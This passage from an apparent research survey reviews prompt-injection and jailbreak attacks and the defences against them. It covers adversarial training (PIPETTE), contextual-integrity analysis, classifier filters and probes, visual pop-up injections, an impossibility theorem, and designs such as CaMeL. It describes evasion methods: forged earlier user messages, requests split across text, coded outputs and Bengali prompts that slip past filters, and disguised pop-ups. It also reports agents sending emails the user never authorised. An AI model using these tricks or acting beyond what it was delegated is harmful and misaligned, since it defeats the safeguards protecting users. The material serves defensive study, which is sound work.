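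To test their explanation, He and colleagues had one language model describe the trick behind each successful attack. Software reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies, and another model rated from 0 to 1 how well that list explained attacks outside the collection. RL-Hammer's score for Qwen3-4B levelled off early at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving too. PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.6. The researchers have not checked these ratings against human judgement, and they don't claim a lack of variety is the only cause of the gap.

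PIPETTE-Red still earns a reward for each successful attack, but it also earns a bonus:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

Here s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the score for how well the known strategies explain it. A reworded copy of an old trick has a high E and earns almost no bonus. Nonsense that resembles no known strategy also earns nothing, because it doesn't work. The software rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon stops earning the bonus.

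Models trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks did best in all four rows, but its collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama. Separating the effect of variety from that of size would require training on equally large samples from each collection. One comparison does support variety over size: for Qwen, PISmith's collection had many more attacks than RL-Hammer's, but training on it brought no consistent benefit over training on RL-Hammer's.

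### What the training costs

The lowest numbers in that table partly reflect weaker agents. With no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before training but only 15% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. An agent that often stops halfway through a task will also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions.

He and colleagues therefore changed the defender's training as well. Before each action, the agent writes down whether the latest text from a tool contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the action serves a goal the user authorised. Training also scores the agent's individual tokens, because a single score for the whole task doesn't show where the agent went wrong. Each token's score is based on how much more likely the model would be to produce it if told to ignore the planted text than if told to obey it. The developer can make this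 comparison during training because they know which text they planted.

With this method, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 65%, slightly more than before training. He and colleagues call the complete system PIPETTE. The next table shows in how many of the 40 hard tasks the stronger of two adaptive attacks succeeded against it.

| Model | Before this training | With an earlier trained defence | With PIPETTE |
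| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 5 (Meta-SecAlign) | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 12 (SecOPD) | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 (instruction hierarchy already built in) | | 4 |

SecOPD, the earlier defence for Qwen, trains a model to respond to a text containing an attack as it would if the attack were removed. Qwen3.6-27B completed 94% of ordinary tasks without either defence, 85% with SecOPD and 93% with PIPETTE.

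PIPETTE looks like a clear advance over these defences, though the attackers were fairly weak. They were 4-billion-parameter models with about 250 attempts at each task, and their instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. An attacker that knew PIPETTE's design might do better, as happened with MELON. He and colleagues also ran only one round of attack and training, so they would have missed any weakness that the training created.

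### Is separation the right goal?

All these methods try to stop the agent from following instructions in outside text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this is the wrong goal for agents that deal with other people, because legitimate messages also change what an agent should do. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should probably pay if she has, but not otherwise. The email contains no hidden command for a defence to remove, and an agent that ignores the claim will turn down genuine refund requests.

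PIPETTE's rule lets outside text supply facts for a goal the user has authorised, but does not let it authorise a new one. This would not settle the matter either. If the user has asked the agent to pay all approved refunds, paying this one serves the user's goal, so the attacker only has to claim falsely that it was approved.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest judging actions by contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, the norms of a setting determine whether it is appropriate to pass on information. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which also describe an agent's action.

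| Parameter | Question about the agent's action | In the refund example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Who made the request? | The employee, or someone pretending to be them |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever owns the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The employer, whose money it is |
| Information type | What is the agent being asked to do or disclose? | Make a payment |
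| Transmission principle | What authorises the action? | The approval, and what the user has asked the agent to handle |

On this view, an attack supplies a false value for one of the parameters. For example, an attacker can misstate the sender by imitating a system message, or claim authority they don't have by telling the model to disregard earlier instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect that as models get better at spotting these crude attacks, attackers will switch to plausible claims that the agent can't check.

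### An experiment with paired emails

To test how current defences handle such claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one email, the clause asserts some authority, for instance that company policy lets the assistant send acknowledgements. In the other, it says only that an automated reply would be fine. The researchers gave each email to an assistant that could send mail, along with one of two user requests. The restrictive request asked only for a summary or something similar, so the assistant should not reply. The permissive request asked it to reply.

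The researchers compared Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign-70B, which is the same model trained further to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| User's request and email | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrictive, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Restrictive, email that asserts authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Permissive, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
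| Permissive, email that asserts authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

Meta-SecAlign did far worse under the restrictive request. Perhaps its training taught it to resist familiar attack phrases without making it better at judging what the user had authorised. This result comes from one trained model and may not hold for other methods.

The false claim of authority made little difference, adding about four points for Llama and three for Meta-SecAlign. Both models often sent emails when the user had asked only for a summary, which was a larger problem. The assistant's instructions to send mail whenever appropriate, without asking the user first, may have contributed. The neutral emails also invited an automated reply. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models misjudge what a user has delegated to them than that false claims deceive them.

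Filters did poorly as well. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard gave higher risk scores to the emails that asserted authority. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen email asserting authority scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the two filters got 0.43 and 0.59. This is a hard test for the filters because their developers trained them to detect attack phrases, and the emails contain none. A filter trained on these emails could probably learn to recognise claims of authority, but it would also flag the true ones, because it has no information about what the user has agreed to.

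In another test, the researchers asked both models to summarise emails and report anything suspicious. The emails contained 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier competition. Neither model sent anything, but Llama flagged 90% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign only 55%. A model trained to disregard planted text may also stop warning the user about it.

False claims were much more effective when an attacker could revise them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to attack an assistant running on the same model. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker could send three separate series of up to 15 emails. The original emails had succeeded in 0.67% of cases, and the revised ones succeeded in 96.7%. Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as genuine. Without further changes, the best of these emails also succeeded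 in 63% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always make a claim that would justify the action if it were true, and an agent that can't check the claim has to treat the true and false versions alike. Appeals to the user's interests raise the same problem. For example, an email may urge the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client is about to leave, which is a good reason if the client exists.

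Their appendix gives a formal version. Take two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has faked the evidence. Let p be the probability that the agent acts on what it sees. It makes a mistake with probability p in the faked situation and 1 − p in the genuine one, so

$$p + (1 - p) = 1, \qquad \max(p,\, 1-p) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

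Whatever value of p the developer chooses, the agent will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. Better training can't change this, because the agent doesn't have the information it needs.

The proof is correct, but it depends on the two situations looking identical. It would apply equally to a human assistant who had no information beyond the email. Office workers deal with the same problem by phoning the head of department to check.

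### Checking a claim or asking the user

If the agent can look up the refund in the company's approval system, it will find an approval in one situation and none in the other, so it can tell them apart and act correctly in both. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a trusted check removes the ambiguity for that pair, and that their proof doesn't establish that ambiguous pairs exist in every application.

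One objection to checking claims is that each kind of check covers only some of them, while an attacker can invent new ones. A digital signature shows which account sent a message, but not whether the message is true or whether a thief has taken over the account. No database records whether a client is losing patience. Still, an agent doesn't need to check every claim. A developer can list the few actions that would do serious harm and require a particular check before each, whatever reason an email gives for it.

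Asking the user works in the same way when the user knows the answer. Most people know whether they told their assistant to reply to somebody, so asking would probably have exposed many of the forged messages in the red-teaming experiment. The 96.7% success rate applies to an agent whose developer had told it not to ask. When the user doesn't know either, asking only passes the decision to someone who lacks the same information. Frequent questions also defeat the purpose of having an agent, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

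Users can answer some of these questions in advance. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said that outside messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 0% and 12%.

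When an agent can't check whether a request is genuine, its developer can still choose which mistake to risk. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the inconvenience to a user of having a genuine request declined counts as one unit of harm. If confirming a false meeting causes 50 units, always confirming causes an average of 0.05 units per request and always declining causes about 1, so the agent should confirm. If making a false payment causes 5,000 units, always paying causes an average of 5 per request, so the agent should decline. The developer can't rely on the attack rate staying at one in 1,000, though, because attackers will send more false requests once they learn that the agent accepts them.

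Training could help an agent recognise which of these cases it faces. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose training on pairs of scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user has delegated. This would address the most common error in their email experiment, in which the user's request already contained what the model needed to know.

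## How well can filters detect adversarial prompts?

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add a filter. Filters work with almost any model, and developers can update them without changing the model. Most of the evidence about filters concerns jailbreaks, where a filter has some chance of recognising forbidden content from the text alone. The text gives a filter much less information about whether a user authorised an action, as the experiment with paired emails showed.

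### How to build a filter

The simplest filters apply a fixed rule. A perplexity filter, for example, uses a language model to score how improbable a text is and blocks any text that scores above a set level. It can catch the gibberish strings that GCG produces, but little else. When Wang and colleagues tried one on nine kinds of jailbreak, it blocked 38% of the GCG prompts and none of the others.

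Most newer filters are language models with extra training. Anthropic's are among the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution" that lists in plain English what the filter should allow and block. The version for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and responses for each category in the constitution. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and disguised some with known jailbreak techniques. The researchers also added a large pool of harmless requests so that the filter would learn not to block them.

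The finished filter scores each text by its estimated probability of being harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the software blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on wrongful blocking.

An input filter reads the prompt and can stop a request before the model starts work. An output filter reads what the model wrote. If it waited for the whole response, the user would have to wait too, so Anthropic's output filter gives a new score after every token. The software cuts off the response as soon as

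$$\max_{t \le T}\, s(x_1, \ldots, x_t) > \tau$$

where s is the score for the first t tokens, T is the number of tokens so far, and τ is the threshold. One high score is enough to stop the response, so a long harmless answer has more chances to set off a false alarm than a short one.

### What a small filter can miss

A filter has to run on every message, so developers usually make it much smaller than the model it protects. The model may then be able to process a language or cipher that the filter can't. When Wang and colleagues tested harmful requests in Bengali, the filter Llama Guard let through 95% of the prompts, and Prompt Guard let through all of them. The protected model, Llama-3-8B, still gave a harmful answer to only about 4% of the requests. A more capable model with equally weak safety training in Bengali might have answered many more.

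Anthropic's 2025 design filtered inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two types of attack that exploited this separation. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text, and the model reassembles them. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in coded language. The output filter checks the answer without the prompt that explains the code, so the answer looks harmless.

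An exchange filter reads the response together with the prompt. It can often recognise a request that was split into pieces once the model starts putting them together.

Disguising a request also makes the model's answers worse, so an attacker gets less reliable instructions. Claude Opus 4 got 74% of a set of difficult science questions right when the researchers asked them normally, but 49% under one attack of this kind and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks is worrying, though, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

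Another remedy uses the model's own reading of the text. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns these into a score with a single weighted sum,

$$z = w \cdot a + b$$

where a is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe is extremely cheap. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one for Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters.

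On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, their probe did almost as well as a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to miss different attacks. However, the attacks were static, and the researchers chose the best mixture using the same data they used to report the result. Probes also require access to the model's activations, so developers who rent a closed model can't use them.

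### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that an application receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks. A filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless messages, which sounds good. It will catch 95 attacks and also block 9,999 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real attacks is

$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

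where r is the share of messages that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the filter catches, and f is its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Even if the filter caught all 100 attacks, the share of alarms that are real attacks would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. To raise it much further, the developer has to reduce the false positive rate, and a test on a few hundred harmless prompts is too small to show whether that rate is 0.1% or 0.01%.

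How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If employees spent two minutes checking each one, they would need over 330 hours to find the 95 attacks. If the software only asks the user to rephrase, false alarms would mildly annoy many users, which may be acceptable if a successful attack would be serious. Attacks may be more common than in this example. If 10,000 of the million messages were attacks, about half of the same filter's alarms would be correct.

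### Harmless prompts that look malicious

False alarms affect some users more than others. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch out for uses much the same words as a shoplifter. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven jailbreak detectors on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They set each detector to block about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then repeated the test after adding look-alikes, labelled as harmless, to the detectors' training data.

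| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Look-alikes blocked | Jailbreaks caught after extra training | Look-alikes blocked after extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 55% | 99% | 26% |
| HSF | 38% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| GradCuff | 90% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| SaP | 73% | 3% | 41% | 1% |

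SelfDefend caught nearly every jailbreak, but it also blocked more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Extra training halved these false alarms without lowering its detection rate. The other six filters caught fewer jailbreaks as their false alarms fell, and SaP's detection rate dropped from 73% to 41%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most existing detectors respond to sensitive words and miss the intent behind them. The results for SelfDefend and HSF fit this conclusion, but SmoothLLM and SaP had no particular trouble with look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The researchers were also comparing these detectors with their own, which blocked only 2% of the look-alikes. However, a quarter of the harmless prompts their detector used for reference were look-alikes.

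A filter's false positive rate also depends on its settings. When Wang and colleagues tested 13 filter configurations on harmless look-alikes from the same public collection, a version of SelfDefend blocked 22% of them, which was still the highest rate of the 13.

The study also found that filters made fewer mistakes when they could read the response. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of the look-alikes when it read only the prompt, but less than 5% when it also read the response. An answer about mirrors and security tags is clearly harmless, even if the shopkeeper's question is ambiguous.

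Filtering the response takes longer than filtering the prompt because the filter has to wait for the response. Most of the filters that Wang and colleagues tested added less than half a second. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, provided the best protection. When it read the prompts, an average of 13.5% of attacks succeeded across the nine kinds of jailbreak, compared with 23.7% without a filter. But it caused some of the longest delays and needed the most memory. These results are for Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, so protection may differ a lot for current models.

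### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the strongest results for a filter. The company was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every forbidden question in a field. Somebody without scientific training would need correct answers to many questions to make a weapon, so a trick that occasionally produces one answer is much less dangerous.

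In the 2025 test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to get forbidden information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 took an active part. They had ten questions to answer and could earn up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a possible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though nine answered more than six questions to that standard.

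The most successful participants often rewrote a question until it seemed harmless, or got very long answers that happened to score well. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been less useful to a criminal than their scores suggest. One person appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter raised an alarm.

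This filter was far too strict for a real product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. But Sharma and colleagues report no human red teaming of this version, so the 2025 paper's good evidence from human attackers applies only to the stricter filter.

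Cunningham and colleagues combined the two in 2026. They tested four systems, starting with a new version of the 2025 design. Red teamers now had eight questions to get answered. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real queries refused |
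| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange filter | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage filter with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that filters now take less compute to run. In a two-stage system, a lightweight filter checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one. Only the second stage can lead to a refusal, so the first can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

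Suppose that the second filter costs one unit per message. In the first two-stage system, the cheap filter cost about a third of a unit and passed on 10% of messages. The final system replaced the cheap filter with a probe that costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5%. The costs for 100 messages are

$$100 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 10 \times 1 \approx 43 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100 \times 0 + 5.5 \times 1 = 5.5$$

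which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. If the 2025 design added about a quarter to the cost of running a model, the final system would add only about 1%. The weakness of this arrangement is that an attack only has to get past the probe, because the second filter never sees what the probe lets through.

For messages that do reach the second stage, the final score is a weighted average of the two:

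$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{filter}}$$

The drop in refusals is smaller than it first looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the earlier figure counted conversations instead of single queries and came from a different set of rules. When they measured the 2025 design the same way as the others, it refused 0.073% of queries. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. Still, 0.05% is very low. That is 500 refusals per million queries, some of which were presumably correct.

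The improvement in security is harder to measure. The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. Red teamers would have found one or none about half the time if the system were exactly as vulnerable as the first two-stage system, and about 12% of the time if it were as vulnerable as the 2025 design. Combined, the three newer systems had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design, and chance is a less likely explanation for that difference. Differences in the Claude models protected, and changes to the questions and rewards during the study, could also have affected the rates.

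The results for universal jailbreaks were similar. Red teamers found four against the 2025 design that got answers to all eight questions, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one against the exchange filter, and it took them 100 hours. They found none against either two-stage system, though they attacked the final one for about 1,700 hours.

But experts from outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. A clean result from the programme therefore did not rule out a universal jailbreak in that system, and the final system's record calls for the same caution.

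### Requests spread over several turns

A filter that reads one message at a time can miss a harmful request that a user splits into harmless-looking questions. The filter can read the whole conversation instead, but that takes more computation as the conversation grows.

Filters that read both sides of a conversation have not been enough to stop multi-turn attacks so far. Wang and colleagues tested three such filters against two attacks. ActorAttack, which used a fixed set of prompts, succeeded 23% of the time without a filter and between 11% and 22% of the time with one. X-Teaming, which revised its approach as the conversation went on, succeeded 91% of the time without a filter and at least 95% of the time with each of the three. The filters probably didn't make X-Teaming more effective, since an adaptive attack's results vary from run to run, but they clearly didn't help. Of all the filters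 in the study, only GradientCuff made much difference, and X-Teaming still succeeded 64% of the time against it.

A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot catch a user who spreads related questions over several conversations or over different companies' models. A provider could check everything an account has asked, but it would have to store more private data, and many people ask related questions for good reasons.

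### Images and hidden links

Agents that use websites often work from a screenshot, so an adversarial prompt can be part of the image. In November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues) tested defences against this kind of attack. The researchers added pop-ups to local copies of ten real websites. The pop-ups looked like routine notices, such as a request to sign in again, but their button led to an attacker's page or downloaded a harmful file (the experiment used harmless stand-ins). The link's address appeared in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

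Earlier benchmarks used pop-ups that openly asked for something harmful, and several defences stopped nearly all of those. The routine-looking notices were much harder to detect. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded in about 90% of runs. Three of the detectors never flagged anything, and a fourth, WARD-2B, reduced the attacker's success rate by only one or two percentage points.

SnapGuard was the exception. Attacks against it succeeded 24% of the time when agents saw only the screenshot and 16% when they also received a list of the page's buttons and links. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check on the image's visual complexity, which the test pages' plain borders happened to trigger. Once an automated attacker could revise the notices and some of the page's appearance, the success rates rose to about 80%.

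The researchers then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. It stopped all the original attacks, but its false alarms on similar, harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 39% for agents that saw only the screenshot and to 77% for the others. The filter had apparently learned to associate pop-ups in general with attacks. The perfect detection rate is also weak evidence, because it was measured on the kind of page used in training, not on new attacks designed to beat the retrained filter.

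All the agents in the main tests ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, and a stronger one might be better at spotting the attacks. The attacks also worked on two other models, though neither was among the largest. Whichever model the agent uses, a genuine sign-in request and a fake one can look identical in a screenshot, so the filter needs the button's destination to tell them apart.

### Blocking persistent users

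A provider can consider a user's messages together. Someone looking for a jailbreak usually fails many times first, so even a filter that catches only half of the attempts produces a long record of suspicious prompts.

Suppose a provider suspends any account that sets off its filter five times in a month. An attacker whose prompts set off the filter half the time will reach that limit after ten attempts on average. If an ordinary user sends 200 messages a month and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them at random, the chance of five false alarms in a month is about two in a million. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 5% of these ordinary users would lose their accounts each month.

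The calculation assumes that false alarms are spread randomly among users, but the same people tend to get them repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter raised false alarms more often on questions about chemistry. If the filter flagged 5% of a chemistry teacher's messages, that teacher would have a 97% chance of reaching the limit. A provider could use the alarms to trigger a human review instead of an automatic suspension.

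This defence makes red-teaming results look better for the defender. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only if the filter had blocked them at least three times, and some of those people might not have got much further in a real product. But attackers can open new accounts, or practise on another model and send only their best attempts.

Suspending users is the wrong response to indirect prompt injection, because the user is the victim. If a filter's alarms about planted text counted against the user's account, an attacker could get a user suspended by sending them five emails containing such text.

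### A theorem about fast filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that if certain cryptographic puzzles exist, no filter much faster than the model it protects can catch every adversarial prompt for every possible model.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but which take a known amount of computing to solve. Running more computers in parallel doesn't produce the solution any sooner. Cryptographers have several candidates for such puzzles, but nobody has proved the assumption that they are this hard to solve.

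Imagine a harmful request locked inside a puzzle, with the whole thing written so that it looks like an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle, and the filter does not. If the filter could nevertheless tell these prompts from ordinary ones, it would have learned something about the contents of the puzzle faster than the assumption allows. It must therefore treat the two kinds of prompt almost identically:

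$$\big|\Pr[\text{block} \mid \text{adversarial}] - \Pr[\text{block} \mid \text{harmless}]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is very small. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless prompts would then catch only about 1% of these adversarial ones, which is no better than blocking messages at random.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that any current model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many ordinary jailbreaks a filter will miss. An attack in plain English contains no puzzle, and a small filter may recognise it easily.

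A filter with as much computing time as the model could also solve the puzzle, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. Ball and colleagues object that a developer could use such a filter in place of the untrusted model, but a filter only has to judge text and may be bad at writing it. Anthropic's 2025 prototype filter used a model as large as the one it protected, which made it expensive to run.

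Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. A fourth deals with output filters, even ones that run for longer than the model. It assumes that the harm in a response is very hard to recognise, which may be true of a complicated business plan with a hidden bad effect but is not usually true of bomb-making instructions.

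The theorems also cover only filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't apply to probes. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the model, but they haven't shown that a probe would succeed. Attackers with full access to a model have already beaten several detectors that use its activations.

Ball and colleagues defend their contrived example by pointing to a weakness in Ethereum contracts that seemed artificial until someone used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. One example can't show how often seemingly artificial weaknesses are exploited, but a milder version of the problem they describe already exists. In the attacks on Anthropic's 2025 filters, the model could reassemble a scattered request that the filter failed to recognise.

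### Are commercial filters oversold?

Detection rates can make a filter seem better than it is, because they usually measure performance against static attacks. A filter that detects 95% of these may still fail against adaptive attacks, which broke commercial products such as Protect AI and Model Armor in 2025. Ball and colleagues also warn against overconfidence in filters that read only the prompt. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account because it has bought a filter may be worse off than a more careful company without one.

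Most people who try to misuse a chatbot aren't experts. They copy prompts from the internet, and a lightweight filter can often block these. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Meta's Prompt Guard filter added almost no delay and needed very little memory. It blocked all 1,000 jailbreak prompts sampled from a collection that real users had shared, about 8% of which worked on the unprotected model. It also cut the success rate of an automated tool called LLM-Fuzzer from 49% to zero. But it did not reduce the success rates of two other attacks, X-Teaming and TAP, the latter of which rewrites its prompts after each failure.

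A filter like this is worth the small overhead on a public chatbot that would otherwise answer many copied prompts. It adds less to a newer model that already refuses nearly all of them, and the developer still has to count the harmless messages it blocks.

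## Can system design limit the harm when an attack succeeds?

System-level defences limit what a model can do once it has been fooled, on the assumption that some message will eventually fool it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they recommend building agents that can do less.

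### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces these defences to computer security research from the 1970s. One principle from that period, least privilege, is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read messages, but it doesn't need to send them or search the user's files. If it logs in as the user, however, it can do everything the user can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

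Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) listed three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The inbox assistant has all three, and removing any one would prevent the theft of the tax documents. Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest to remove. Doing so requires more than blocking email, because an agent can also leak data by loading an image from a web address that contains the data.

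Meta published a similar rule in October 2025. As quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), it limits an agent to at most two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of an Email-Bot that reads new messages, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies. If a task needs all three properties, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

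Meta's rule covers more than theft, since "changing something" includes making a payment or deleting a file. But the accompanying diagram overstates the protection by labelling every pair of properties "safe". An agent with no private data could still read a fraudster's web page and repeat the fraud on a public forum. The one-session limit also helps only if nothing carries over to later sessions. If the assistant saves notes on a stranger's email and reads them next week, the stranger's text enters the new session.

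Email-Bot needs all three properties to do its job, so under this rule a person has to supervise it. A developer who wants less supervision needs finer control over which data can reach which tool.

### How CaMeL handles the inbox

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. A trusted planner has the tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to an isolated reader that has no tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed this pattern into a system called CaMeL in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planner writes a short Python program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and checks each tool call.

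Suppose the user asks for a summary of unread messages, one of which is from the stranger. The planner receives only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a program that fetches the messages, passes them to the reader to summarise and shows the user the result. The reader processes the stranger's text, which may mislead it. But the reader can only return text, and the program has no step that searches for tax documents or sends an email.

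The attack is harder to stop when the user does want to send something. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a tax form to their accountant, whose address is in her last email. The planner might write this program, shown here in simplified form:

```
messages = search_email("accountant")
address  = reader("Find the accountant's address", messages)
form     = get_file("tax form")
send_email(to=address, attachment=form)
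```

The planner never receives the address itself and refers to it only by the name `address`. If the stranger poses as the accountant in the email, the reader may return the stranger's address. The program still takes the four steps the user wanted, so fixing the plan in advance does not prevent the theft.

CaMeL therefore also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the interpreter sets these tags, so a persuasive email can't change them. In one of that paper's examples, the reader's answer counts as private if any of the text it read was private. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks a policy, a small piece of code that compares the recipient with the tax form's permitted readers. The stranger isn't one of them, so the interpreter stops the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes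 that such a policy works even when the reader took the address from a poisoned message. If the accountant really has changed her address, the check will also stop the email to her until the user approves it.

Labels are less reliable when software only shows them to a model and lets it decide what to do. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) tested agents that received malicious messages from other agents. With a strongly worded label marking the source as untrusted, the share of attacks the model failed to refuse fell by 56 to 61 percentage points. The label helped less when the attacker added a false header that made the message appear to come from the user.

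### What CaMeL guarantees and what it leaves open

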